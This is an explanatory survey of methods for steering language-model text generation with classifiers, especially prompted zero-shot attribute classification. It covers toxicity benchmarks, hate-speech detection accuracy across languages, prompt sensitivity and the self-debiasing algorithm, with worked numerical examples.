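# Prompted language models as zero-shot attribute classifiers for steering text generation

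## Controlling generated text with trained classifiers (to 2021)

Controlled text generation means making a language model write text that has or lacks a chosen property, called an attribute, such as a positive tone or insulting language. Since 2021, one family of methods has used a language model itself to recognise the attribute. A person describes the attribute in ordinary words, the model returns probabilities, and those probabilities steer what it or another model writes. The approach is called "zero-shot" because it uses only the description and needs no labelled examples. In earlier methods, researchers had to train a separate classifier on labelled text for each attribute. The prompted methods inherited much from these, including the rule for combining a language model with a classifier and most of the tests.

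### How a language model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025), a set of lecture slides, defines a language model as a model that takes some text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Together, these probabilities form the next-token distribution. The prompt is the text that a person gives the model to continue.

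Suppose the prompt is "The party was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model might give "okay" a probability of 0.5, "awful" 0.3 and "amazing" 0.2. Decoding turns these probabilities into text. A program picks one token, adds it to the prompt, runs the model again to get new probabilities, and repeats this until the text is long enough.

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides methods for choosing tokens into deterministic and random ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, while beam search extends several partial texts at once and returns the most likely complete text it finds. Both tend to produce repetitive prose. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after excluding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add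 up to at least p.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "okay" has a probability of 0.5 and a full stop after it has a probability of 0.4, the pair has a probability of 0.2. Long products become too small for a computer to handle accurately, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here, −0.693 plus −0.916 gives −1.609, the natural logarithm of 0.2. These logarithms are called log-probabilities, and the closer a text's log-probability is to zero, the more likely the text.

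Most of the experiments up to 2021 used GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI that comes in sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It is a base model, which means it was trained only to predict text. Its training data was 40 gigabytes of English from the web. A base model continues a prompt with whatever tends to follow such words in its training data, including abuse. Instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests and usually to refuse harmful ones.

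### The rule behind guided generation

Letting the model write freely and discarding every text that lacks the attribute wastes a lot of computation, and it fails if the model almost never produces an acceptable text. The alternative is to change the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each step.

Write *text* for the words so far, *t* for a candidate token and *a* for the attribute. The quantity to find is P(t | text, a), the probability of the token given that the text has the attribute. There are two ways to work out the chance that *t* comes next and the text has *a*, depending on which of the two comes first in the calculation:

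P(t | text) × P(a | text + t) = P(a | text) × P(t | text, a)

Dividing both sides by P(a | text) isolates the quantity on the right. That divisor is the same for every candidate token, so a program can leave it out and rescale the results at the end so that they add up to one. What remains is a form of Bayes' rule, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

P(t | text, a) ∝ P(t | text) × P(a | text + t)

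The first factor is the ordinary next-token distribution. A classifier estimates the second, which is the probability that the text has the attribute after the candidate token is added.

Suppose the attribute is positive sentiment, and a classifier gives 0.9 to "The party was amazing", 0.5 to the version with "okay" and 0.1 to the version with "awful". Multiplying these by the language model's probabilities gives 0.18, 0.25 and 0.03. After rescaling, "amazing" rises from 0.20 to 0.39, "okay" rises from 0.50 to 0.54, and "awful" falls from 0.30 to 0.07. Many methods also raise the classifier's probability to a power, which no longer strictly follows Bayes' rule but strengthens the steering and is often useful. With a power of 2, "amazing" reaches 0.56 and overtakes "okay".

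Steering with a classifier takes a lot of compute because each candidate token makes a different text, so an ordinary classifier has to run once per candidate. Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022) point out in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* that vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens. At that rate, a 20-token continuation takes hundreds of thousands of classifier runs.

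### PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts

Four methods from 2019 to 2021 avoided this cost in different ways. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced PPLM, which changes the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next-token distribution, instead of scoring candidates one by one. At each step, a small classifier estimates the attribute from the hidden states. The program then calculates how to change those states to raise the estimate (the gradient), makes a small change in that direction, and repeats this three to ten times before computing a new distribution. Further terms keep the new distribution near the old one, because text optimised only for a classifier's score soon stops making sense.

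PPLM's classifier could be a list of topic words, which needs no labels, or a single trained layer. Dathathri and colleagues trained the sentiment layer on SST-5, a set of movie reviews with human ratings, and the toxicity layer on comments from a toxicity-detection competition. In human ratings, PPLM raised the share of texts with the intended sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6%, and to 73.7% when it also generated several versions and kept the best-scoring one. But the method was slow. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) timed it at 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

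*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) gets the second factor for the entire vocabulary from two runs of a language model. Krause and colleagues trained a mid-sized GPT-2 further on labelled texts, each preceded by a code naming its class, so that the model could write in either class. They then turned it into a classifier by using Bayes' rule a second time. If a text is more likely after the "positive" code than after the "negative" code, it is probably positive. In their toy example, "amazing" has a probability of 0.09 after "The party was" with the positive code and 0.01 with the negative one, which makes the text positive with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. The comparison cancels whatever the two classes share, so "cinematic", which has a high probability under both codes because the training texts were movie reviews, comes out at a neutral 0.5.

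GeDi compares the probability of the whole text so far under the two codes and corrects for length. Without the correction, the estimates for long texts drift to 0 or 1 for every candidate, so they no longer help to choose between them. The labels came from IMDb movie reviews, toxic and non-toxic online comments, and news articles sorted by topic. Generation with GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unsteered model and 3.116 for PPLM.

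Another difficulty is that the classifier has to judge unfinished text. For *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier on the beginnings of texts, giving each the label of the complete text. It therefore estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute, which allows a kind of planning. In one test, the program had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". It could have produced "clear" after seven syllables, but it produced "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

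FUDGE limits computation by running a lightweight classifier on only the 200 tokens that the language model rates most likely. A token outside the 200 cannot be chosen, however well it would suit the attribute, but Yang and Klein found that the shortcut worked well in practice. For couplets and topics, they used 10 million texts from GPT-2, which a program could label using rhymes, stresses and later words. Formality was harder to define by rule, so they used GYAFC, a collection of sentences labelled for formality. When they steered a Spanish–English translation system, the average formality score rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with no loss in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style-transfer model raised formality to 0.97 but cut BLEU by more than half and lost much of the original meaning, which illustrates why the first factor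 in the rule matters.

DExperts needs two additional language models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained an "expert" on wanted text and an "anti-expert" on unwanted text, then multiplied each token's ordinary probability by the ratio of the two:

new P(t | text) ∝ P(t | text) × [P_expert(t | text) / P_anti-expert(t | text)]^α

The number α sets the strength of the steering; Liu and colleagues used 2 for toxicity. If the two models are accurate, then by Bayes' rule this ratio is proportional to the odds of the attribute. FUDGE uses the probability instead, which steers less strongly. With α = 1 and ratios of 9 for "amazing", 1 for "okay" and 1/9 for "awful", the probability of "amazing" in the party example rises to 0.77, compared with 0.39 under FUDGE. To keep the text fluent, the program first discards tokens with low probability under the original model, so the extra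 models cannot reintroduce them.

For toxicity, DExperts was trained on about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones, all labeled by humans. When trained for three minutes on only around 650 comments, it still reduced toxicity to about the same level as GeDi did.

### Measuring toxicity and fluency

To compare such methods, researchers needed prompts that tend to make a model generate toxic text. Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts from sentences in a large collection of English web pages. They took 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, from mild to severe, and split each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts are themselves toxic.

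In the standard test, a model writes 25 continuations for each prompt. One measure is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Another is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation counts as toxic. Both describe the model's worst output for each prompt. Even on non-toxic prompts, the share with at least one toxic continuation was 0.48 for GPT-2 and 0.50 for the much larger GPT-3.

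For 1,225 prompts, each of the five unmodified models that Gehman and colleagues tested produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. These prompts form the "challenging" subset, which later work on prompted steering uses heavily. Many are already toxic, while others look harmless but break off at an opening quotation mark or partway through a set phrase.

The scores come from the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Given a short text, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute. Its main attribute, toxicity, means a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the kind that makes people leave a discussion. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and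 Schütze, 2021), which began the prompted approach, uses six of these seven attributes, leaving out insult. It counts a text as having an attribute if Perspective gives that attribute a probability of at least 50%.

Perspective became the field's default tool for measuring toxicity, despite known faults. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

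A method can score well on toxicity by producing gibberish, so researchers also report perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to the text's tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, it is about 2.24, as if the model had been choosing, on average, among 2.24 equally likely tokens.

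Perplexity figures from different papers often measure different things. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of the steered model's output as an estimate of its fluency. Schick and colleagues computed the steered model's own perplexity on Wikitext-2, a standard set of existing text, to see how much steering had damaged its ability to predict ordinary prose.

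Low perplexity also does not guarantee good writing. In the couplet test, Yang and Klein recorded a perplexity of 334 for Shakespeare's lines and 44 for unsteered GPT-2's. In their topic test, a model with extra training had a lower perplexity than plain GPT-2 (24.9 against 37.1), even though it often kept repeating the topic words.

With these measures, Liu and colleagues compared three of the four methods on non-toxic prompts:

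| Method | Share of prompts with a toxic continuation among 25 | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.128 | 32.4 |

GeDi removed much of the toxicity but raised perplexity considerably, while DExperts removed more with a smaller increase. The PPLM result is odd, since Gehman and colleagues had found a large drop, from 0.48 to 0.17. But they used a smaller GPT-2, and because PPLM requires so much computation, they drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it, which leaves fewer chances for a toxic one to turn up. Human raters also saw a smaller difference than the one in the table. When they compared single continuations, they picked DExperts as less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse.

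Later work showed that neither special language models nor classifiers for unfinished text were essential. In 2022 Sitdikov and colleagues ran an existing toxicity classifier on the 100 most likely tokens at each step and obtained both lower toxicity and lower perplexity than DExperts. A search of the model-sharing site Hugging Face returned roughly 10,000 classifiers, but these too had been trained on labelled data.

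### Attributes without labelled data

Labels are plentiful for toxicity in English and for the sentiment of movie reviews, but not for most of the attributes one might want to control. Schick and colleagues noted that large enough datasets do not exist for many relevant biases and behaviours, or for many languages. Perspective could not make up for the missing data, because it covers only 18 languages and its attributes do not include gender bias, for example.

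DExperts worked with only 650 labelled comments, but every attribute in every language needs its own set of that size, and Liu and colleagues found that results kept improving with more. Lists of banned words avoid labelling but achieve little. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, a word filter lowered the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation only from 0.48 to 0.43.

Krause and colleagues found a way to partly avoid the need for labels. They trained GeDi on labelled articles from three news topics, then steered GPT-2 towards a fourth by giving only its name. The share of generated texts on the new topic rose from 6% to 62% for sports and from 4% to 36% for business, but only from 22% to 30% for world news. The model had evidently learned enough about many of the topic names from ordinary text prediction to recognise topics for which it had no labels. Schick and colleagues used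 no labels at all, giving a pretrained model only a short description of the attribute.

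## Asking a model whether a text has an attribute (2021 to now)

Before Schick and colleagues tried to steer a model with a description of an attribute, they checked whether pretrained models could recognise that attribute. They took texts written by a language model, asked in plain English whether each one contained the attribute, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They called this self-diagnosis. It is a form of yes/no classification, which works the same way whether the text comes from the model itself, another model or a person.

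### Self-diagnosis

The prompt starts with the text in quotation marks. The next line is a question, such as "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?", and the last line is "Answer:". For other attributes, a different description replaces "a threat". Schick and colleagues took most of their descriptions almost word for word from Perspective, changing "comment" to "language". Perspective's descriptions were meant for human readers, and Schick and colleagues did not tune them for the models.

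The model does not have to write out an answer. After "Answer:" it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program looks up only two of them. With *a* standing for the attribute, as before:

P(a | text) = P(Yes | prompt) / [P(Yes | prompt) + P(No | prompt)]

Suppose the text is "I'm going to hunt you down!" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.04. The remaining 0.84 goes to other tokens, such as "It" or "The", which could begin a longer answer. The formula gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75. For "I'm going to call you tonight", the model might give "Yes" 0.03 and "No" 0.09, so the result is 0.25. The formula divides by the sum of the two probabilities because the raw probability of "Yes" depends partly on how likely the model is to give a one-word answer. The result estimates the same quantity that GeDi and FUDGE needed a trained classifier to estimate.

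Schick and colleagues ran the test on texts that GPT-2 had generated for RealToxicityPrompts. For each of six attributes, they picked the 10,000 texts with the highest Perspective scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. On each set of 20,000 texts, they tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of T5, a Google model trained to fill in gaps in text.

The larger models were much more accurate. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, classified 72.7% of the texts correctly on average, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with Perspective's scores (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The largest T5, with 11 billion, classified 87.3% correctly, and its correlation was 0.74.

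These figures are impressive for models not trained on the task. But the test was easier than it sounds, because its texts came from the two ends of Perspective's scale and included few borderline cases, which classifiers and people find hardest.

The accuracy figures also depend on labels, because Schick and colleagues used 2,000 labelled examples to choose the cut-off above which a text counted as toxic, instead of fixing it at 0.5. For example, a model that leans towards "Yes" might give 0.9 to every threat and 0.7 to every harmless text. A cut-off of 0.5 would then label every text a threat, while a cut-off of 0.8 would classify them all correctly. The accuracies are therefore not strictly zero-shot, but the correlations are, since they need no cut-off. Steering is also less exposed to this problem, because it depends on differences in the estimate between candidate tokens.

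The labels also came from Perspective, which makes mistakes. For toxicity, GPT2-XL's estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with Perspective's scores. Gehman and colleagues had found almost the same correlation, 0.65, between Perspective and human annotators on a small sample. These figures don't show that GPT2-XL was as good a judge as a person, because they come from different texts and a model can match Perspective's scores by making the same errors, such as treating any swear word as toxic.

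Schick and colleagues then changed the prompt to see how much the results depended on it. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" or swapping individual words in the question made little difference. Removing the quotation marks lowered accuracy slightly. But removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered it severely for almost all the models, even though those words carry no information about the attribute. This is probably because a base model continues whatever kind of document the prompt resembles, and without the two labels the prompt looks less like a list of questions and answers.

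They also tried several descriptions of toxicity. When the question mentioned "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models fell to chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. GPT2-XL performed about equally with every description. Both T5 models did best with wording taken from Perspective. This may partly be an artefact, because Perspective also supplied the labels.

Self-diagnosis works on finished text, so by itself it can only help discard bad texts afterwards. Schick and colleagues therefore designed self-debiasing, which acts while the model is generating text.

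### Generative classification

A yes/no question reduces the model's judgement to a single token. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, tried the reverse, measuring how likely the text itself is after two opposite instructions. One prompt begins "Write a text that contains" and the other "Write a text that doesn't contain", and both end with the attribute description. For each prompt, the program adds up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens:

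s(prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

It then compares the two sums:

P(a | text) = e^s(with) / [e^s(with) + e^s(without)]

For example, the text might be "You disgust me" and the attribute "insults". After the first prompt, the three words might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.0015. After the second, they might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.0005. The probability that the text is insulting is then 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0005) = 0.75. Only "disgust" affects the result, because the other two words are equally likely after either prompt.

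This is GeDi's calculation, except that descriptions replace the class codes that GeDi's model had to learn from labelled text. It assumes that texts with and without the attribute are equally common. As with GeDi, two runs are enough to score every candidate token, which is the main practical advantage over a yes/no question.

Wang and Chang had two reasons to expect better results from this method. First, GPT-2 was trained to predict text, but it may never have seen a yes/no question about hate speech. Second, every word of the text can contribute evidence, so the result does not depend on a single answer.

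They tested GPT2-large, with 774 million parameters, on three sets of social media posts that people had labelled. SBIC covers many kinds of offensive content. In HateXplain, the posts labelled as hate mostly contain ethnic slurs, especially against black people. In Civility, about a third of the offensive posts target a group and the rest target individuals.

Their measure, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 for offensive texts and the F1 for inoffensive ones, so a classifier cannot score well by always giving the more common label. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that have the attribute, with recall, the share of texts with the attribute that the classifier flags. It is low if either one is low. Random guessing gets a macro-F1 of about 0.50.

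| Method | SBIC | HateXplain | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Yes/no classification | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Generative classification | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Generative classification with sample posts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In the last row, the prompts also included a few random, unlabeled posts from the same dataset to show the model what kind of text to expect. This helped on all three datasets, but the scores stayed close to chance. On Civility, a simple word list scored higher than every method that used the language model. Wang and Chang attribute this to the keyword searches used to collect the dataset.

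Wang and Chang used labels to choose the best-performing prompt for each dataset, which raised even these modest scores. On HateXplain, generative classification scored only 0.39 with a prompt about "offensive or toxic content", 0.43 with one about "hatespeech", and 0.54 with one about ethnic slurs and insults to black people. The yes/no question was just as sensitive to wording. Its scores on SBIC ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, and the lowest came from a prompt with a long list of adjectives such as "rude", "toxic" and "hateful".

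Some of the errors are hard to explain as a misunderstanding of toxicity. For example, the model flagged a server's log entry about a failed password. It also flagged a sad post about spending New Year's Eve alone, apparently because of a swear word, but did not flag a racist joke about the cotton in pill bottles.

These results aren't directly comparable with the 72.7% that GPT2-XL achieved in self-diagnosis, because the tests differ too much. These come from GPT2-large, which is about half the size, on posts that people had written and human annotators had labelled, with the borderline cases left in. At least some of the 2021 success probably came from the choice of texts.

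A test at Amazon supports this reading. In *Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language*, Bauer, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues asked GPT-Neo, an open base model with 1.3 billion parameters, whether 1,209 texts from Reddit contained bias. Human annotators had judged that about half of them did. The model was right 42.1% of the time. The same comparison of "Yes" and "No" was right 50.3% of the time when the prompt contained only the text, so adding the question lowered accuracy. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt raised accuracy only to 50.9%.

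Part of the shortfall may come from the cut-off, which Bauer and colleagues fixed at 0.5. They also asked about "bias" in general, which is vaguer than "a threat". They themselves attributed the shortfall to their use of real comments, since Schick and colleagues had used machine-written texts with extreme scores.

In another experiment, Bauer and colleagues asked GPT-Neo to name the kind of bias in a text, using many different wordings. For texts biased against a political affiliation, all the wordings with accuracy above 80% contained the word "bias", and all those with accuracy below 10% contained "toxicity" instead. They suggested that "political" often occurs near "bias" in the training data. If so, the model was partly completing a familiar phrase regardless of the text.

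### How accurate newer models are

The 2021 prompt format is still in use. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), every prompt consists of a question, the message and the word "Answer:". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) has Anthropic's Claude models rate comments by choosing one of four letters, using definitions of "toxic" and "very toxic" that closely follow Perspective's. Today's models, however, are much larger than GPT-2, and nearly all are instruction-tuned, so they can use a page-long definition.

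Instruction tuning also brought new problems, because a model trained to avoid harmful content may refuse to discuss a hateful post or flag harmless ones. *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports both problems in Llama 2 7B (2023). A plain question produced F1 scores of 33 to 38 out of 100 in Bengali, English, German and Hindi. Defining both hate speech and its absence in the prompt raised F1 by an average of 7%, but the model still strongly favoured the label "hate speech". A prompt that discouraged refusals also did better than the plain question.

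#### Languages other than English

The broadest recent comparison covers 14 languages. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, tested several models on hate-speech datasets, most of them collected from Twitter, in which roughly half of the test posts were hateful in most languages. They compared zero-shot prompting with models that they had trained further on labelled posts in the same language. Some of the F1 scores, out of 100, were:

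| Language | GPT-4o, zero-shot | Gemma 4 4B, zero-shot | Gemma 4 4B, trained on labelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 87 | 97 |
| French | 77 | 78 | 95 |
| Turkish | 71 | 58 | 92 |
| Hindi | 67 | 64 | 84 |
| Korean | 60 | 55 | 81 |
| Bengali | 53 | 60 | 78 |
| Urdu | 45 | 50 | 88 |

In English, prompting now works far better than it did with GPT-2. Model size also no longer reliably predicts how well it works. Gemma 4 4B, which can run on an ordinary computer, had a zero-shot average of 65 across all 14 languages, the same as GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger model from 2024.

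Zero-shot scores drop steeply outside the major European languages, and in Urdu they are near or below chance. This weakens one of the original arguments for prompting, that it would help where labelled data is scarce. Languages with few labelled datasets also tend to have less pretraining text from which a model can learn what abuse looks like.

Adapting the prompting strategy to the language, or translating the text into English, can improve a model's results. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) reports that Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested eight languages other than English in 2025 and found that different languages need different prompting strategies. It also cites a 2024 experiment with three South Asian languages, in which translating the posts into English first worked better than prompting in the original language.

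Training on labelled posts beat zero-shot prompting in all 14 languages. The gap may overstate how much better the trained models are at recognizing hate speech, because each dataset has its own definition and labelling habits. A trained model can learn these, whereas a prompted model is given only the question.

Results for models tested outside their training language suggest that such habits account for much of the gap. Bokaei and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on English posts, and it scored 78 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German. GPT-4o, with no training on the task, scored 77, 75 and 75. The advantage of training on labelled English posts had more or less disappeared on a different dataset in a related language.

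*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found training more useful. A model with 4 billion parameters clearly improved on its zero-shot results after training on a collection of harmful-content datasets. It generally improved even on datasets left out of its training, so it had learned something more general than one dataset's conventions. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt did not reliably improve results.

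#### Rare attributes

Hateful posts are much rarer online than in test sets where they make up half the posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew representative samples from all public tweets posted on one day in 2022 and had three annotators label each tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful.

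When an attribute is this rare, most of the texts that even a good classifier flags are false positives. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 tweets, 290 are hateful, and it catches 261 of them. It also flags about 4,990 non-hateful tweets, so only about one flag in twenty is correct.

Tonneau and colleagues found this pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which reached high recall only with very low precision. Their prompt gave a definition of hate speech, a list of its common forms and an instruction to leave out posts that were merely offensive. Perspective and the other trained classifiers had similar trouble, and all of them did worst in the non-European languages. The task is hard for people too, as the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

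The trained classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at sorting them into two groups. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Ranking is also closer to what steering requires. It is still unknown whether GPT-5.1 would rank tweets equally well, since Tonneau and colleagues had it return only a 1 or a 0. The formula from 2021 would have turned the probabilities of those two answers into a score.

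Toxic text is also far more common in steering experiments that use RealToxicityPrompts than on Twitter, so a larger share of the flags would be correct.

#### Implicit hate and dialect

Hateful text without slurs or swear words, such as the joke about pill bottles, has been difficult to classify from the start. How much it affects a model's score depends on the dataset. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that 87% of the hateful sentences in IHC, a hate-speech dataset, are implicit, compared with about 35% of the toxic comments in a Jigsaw dataset and 34% of the offensive posts in OffensEval. A model that reacts mainly to rude words could therefore do well on the Jigsaw dataset and OffensEval but badly on IHC.

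GPT-2 missed implicit hate, but later models have tended to flag it where there is none. *Don't Go to Extremes* (2024), cited in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), reported that large language models were excessively sensitive on this task and that their confidence poorly matched how often they were right. Over-sensitivity is also a problem for steering. If a model treats any mention of a minority as a sign of hate, steering away from hate will also steer away from the topic.

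Dialect can also cause false alarms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. One cause was the labels, because annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the problem persists in toxic-bert, a widely used trained classifier, which scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English.

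Prompting doesn't need these labels, so Wang and Chang hoped it would be less biased against minorities, but they warned that a pretrained model could have absorbed similar biases from its training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes work by Hofmann and colleagues that supports this warning. Language models made fairly positive statements about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, yet judged people negatively when only their dialect hinted at their race. The filters that developers use to clean training data add to the problem by removing a disproportionate amount of text in African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in several major datasets. A zero-shot classifier therefore avoids the prejudices of one group of annotators, but it was trained on little text that shows how speakers of the dialect normally write.

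### How much the prompt still matters

With GPT-2, a single word in a description could determine whether the method worked. Newer models give more stable answers, but some changes unrelated to the attribute still affect those answers a lot.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports the effect of swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in a multiple-choice prompt. On the Ethics benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B flagged every harmless text before the swap and 42% of them after it. Gemma 2 9B missed 6% of the harmful texts before the swap and 46% after, while its false alarms fell from 26% to 4%. Qwen 2.5 7B changed less. These are small models from 2024, but researchers often use models of this kind for steering because their probabilities are open to inspection. A preference for one letter distorts the two probabilities that yes/no classification compares. Averaging over both orders would cancel some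 of this distortion but would require a second run.

Larger and more recent models have the same problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions constant and varied the set-up in ways that most researchers would consider harmless: whether the models answered the two questions together or separately, whether they saw the tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and whether they had to state their confidence. Each model went through all 12 resulting designs three times.

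The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. The model mattered most. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, and the older, cheaper GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8%. The effects of the design were unpredictable. For example, showing tweets in groups raised the share for three models and lowered it for the other four.

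Reiter and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The median was 0.91 when they repeated the same design with the same model, 0.76 between different designs, and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators. Getting the same answer from a repeated prompt is therefore weak evidence that a slightly different prompt would produce that answer, and even weaker evidence that people would agree with it. Questionnaire design also affects people's answers, but compared with five versions of a human survey on the same tweets, the models' results varied 1.4 times as much for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech.

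Asking the models how sure they were did not solve the problem. Their stated confidence predicted fairly well whether they would give the same label again, with an average error of 5 to 10 percentage points. In predicting whether the human majority would agree, it was off by 11 points for hate speech and 16 for offensive language. Asking for a confidence score also added 2.3 percentage points to the share of tweets that the models called offensive. These results do not carry over directly to self-diagnosis, which uses the ratio of "Yes" to "No" probabilities rather than a stated percentage.

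None of these experiments shows whether a model applies the description it receives or uses its own idea of the attribute. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They had three models label the same texts under competing definitions that researchers use, and counted how many labels changed. As a control, they paraphrased a definition without changing its rules and counted the changes again. If the content of the definition had no effect on the labels, the two counts should be about the same.

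For all six concepts and all three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5), a new definition changed more labels than a paraphrase did. The difference was largest for protests, where a new definition changed 39.5% of Gemma's labels and a paraphrase changed 5.6%. All three models labeled a text about roughly a dozen people demonstrating outside a school as a protest when the definition required at least three participants, but not when it required fifty, and their outputs cited the number of participants as the reason. This is much stronger evidence that a model's labels depend on the description it is given than anything from the GPT-2 period.

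For hate speech, the effect was smaller. A different definition changed between 2.9% and 5.0% of the labels, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% for a paraphrase. These percentages are low partly because hate speech was rare among the 600 comments. The choice of definition still made a large relative difference, since Claude Sonnet 5 found about 4 hateful comments under the strictest definition and about 20 under the broadest. But paraphrases caused nearly half as many changes as new definitions did, so the wording affected the labels even when the meaning stayed the same.

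## Self-debiasing: avoiding words that a description of harm makes likelier (2021)

For self-debiasing, Schick and colleagues used the same attribute descriptions as for self-diagnosis, but without the question. The idea is to tell the model that harmful text is coming, see which tokens become likelier as a result, and make those tokens less likely in the real output. (The similarly named *Self-Debias* (2026) is a different method, which trains models to correct biased steps in their own reasoning.)

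### The algorithm

At each step, the program runs the model twice. The first run uses the text so far. The second uses the same text with an extra line in front of it, such as "The following text contains a threat:". Because a base model continues whatever kind of document it is given, the extra line raises the probability of words that tend to occur in threats. For each candidate token *t*, the program subtracts the second probability from the first:

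Δ(t) = P(t | text) − P(t | description + text)

A negative difference means that the description made the token likelier. The program turns the difference into a multiplier, α:

α(t) = 1 if Δ(t) ≥ 0

α(t) = e^(λ × Δ(t)) if Δ(t) < 0, but never less than 0.01

It then multiplies each token's ordinary probability by α(t) and rescales the results so they add up to one. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the steering. After picking a token, the program adds it to both versions of the text, so they always differ only in the extra line.

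Suppose the text is "My boss is a", the description is "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and λ is 10. With only three possible tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Plain probability | Probability after the description | Difference | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| genius | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.675 |
| moron | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.135 | 0.055 |
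| pilot | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.270 |

The multiplier for "moron" is e^(10 × −0.2), or e^−2. Before rescaling, the three values are 0.5, 0.041 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.741, gives the last column. The probability that "moron" loses goes to the other two tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, so "genius" remains 2.5 times as likely as "pilot".

Schick and colleagues also considered a simpler rule that would give every token with a negative difference a probability of zero. But they wanted to measure perplexity on existing text, and a single token with zero probability in that text would have made the perplexity infinite. The exponential is always above zero in theory, but some values were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so they added the minimum of 0.01.

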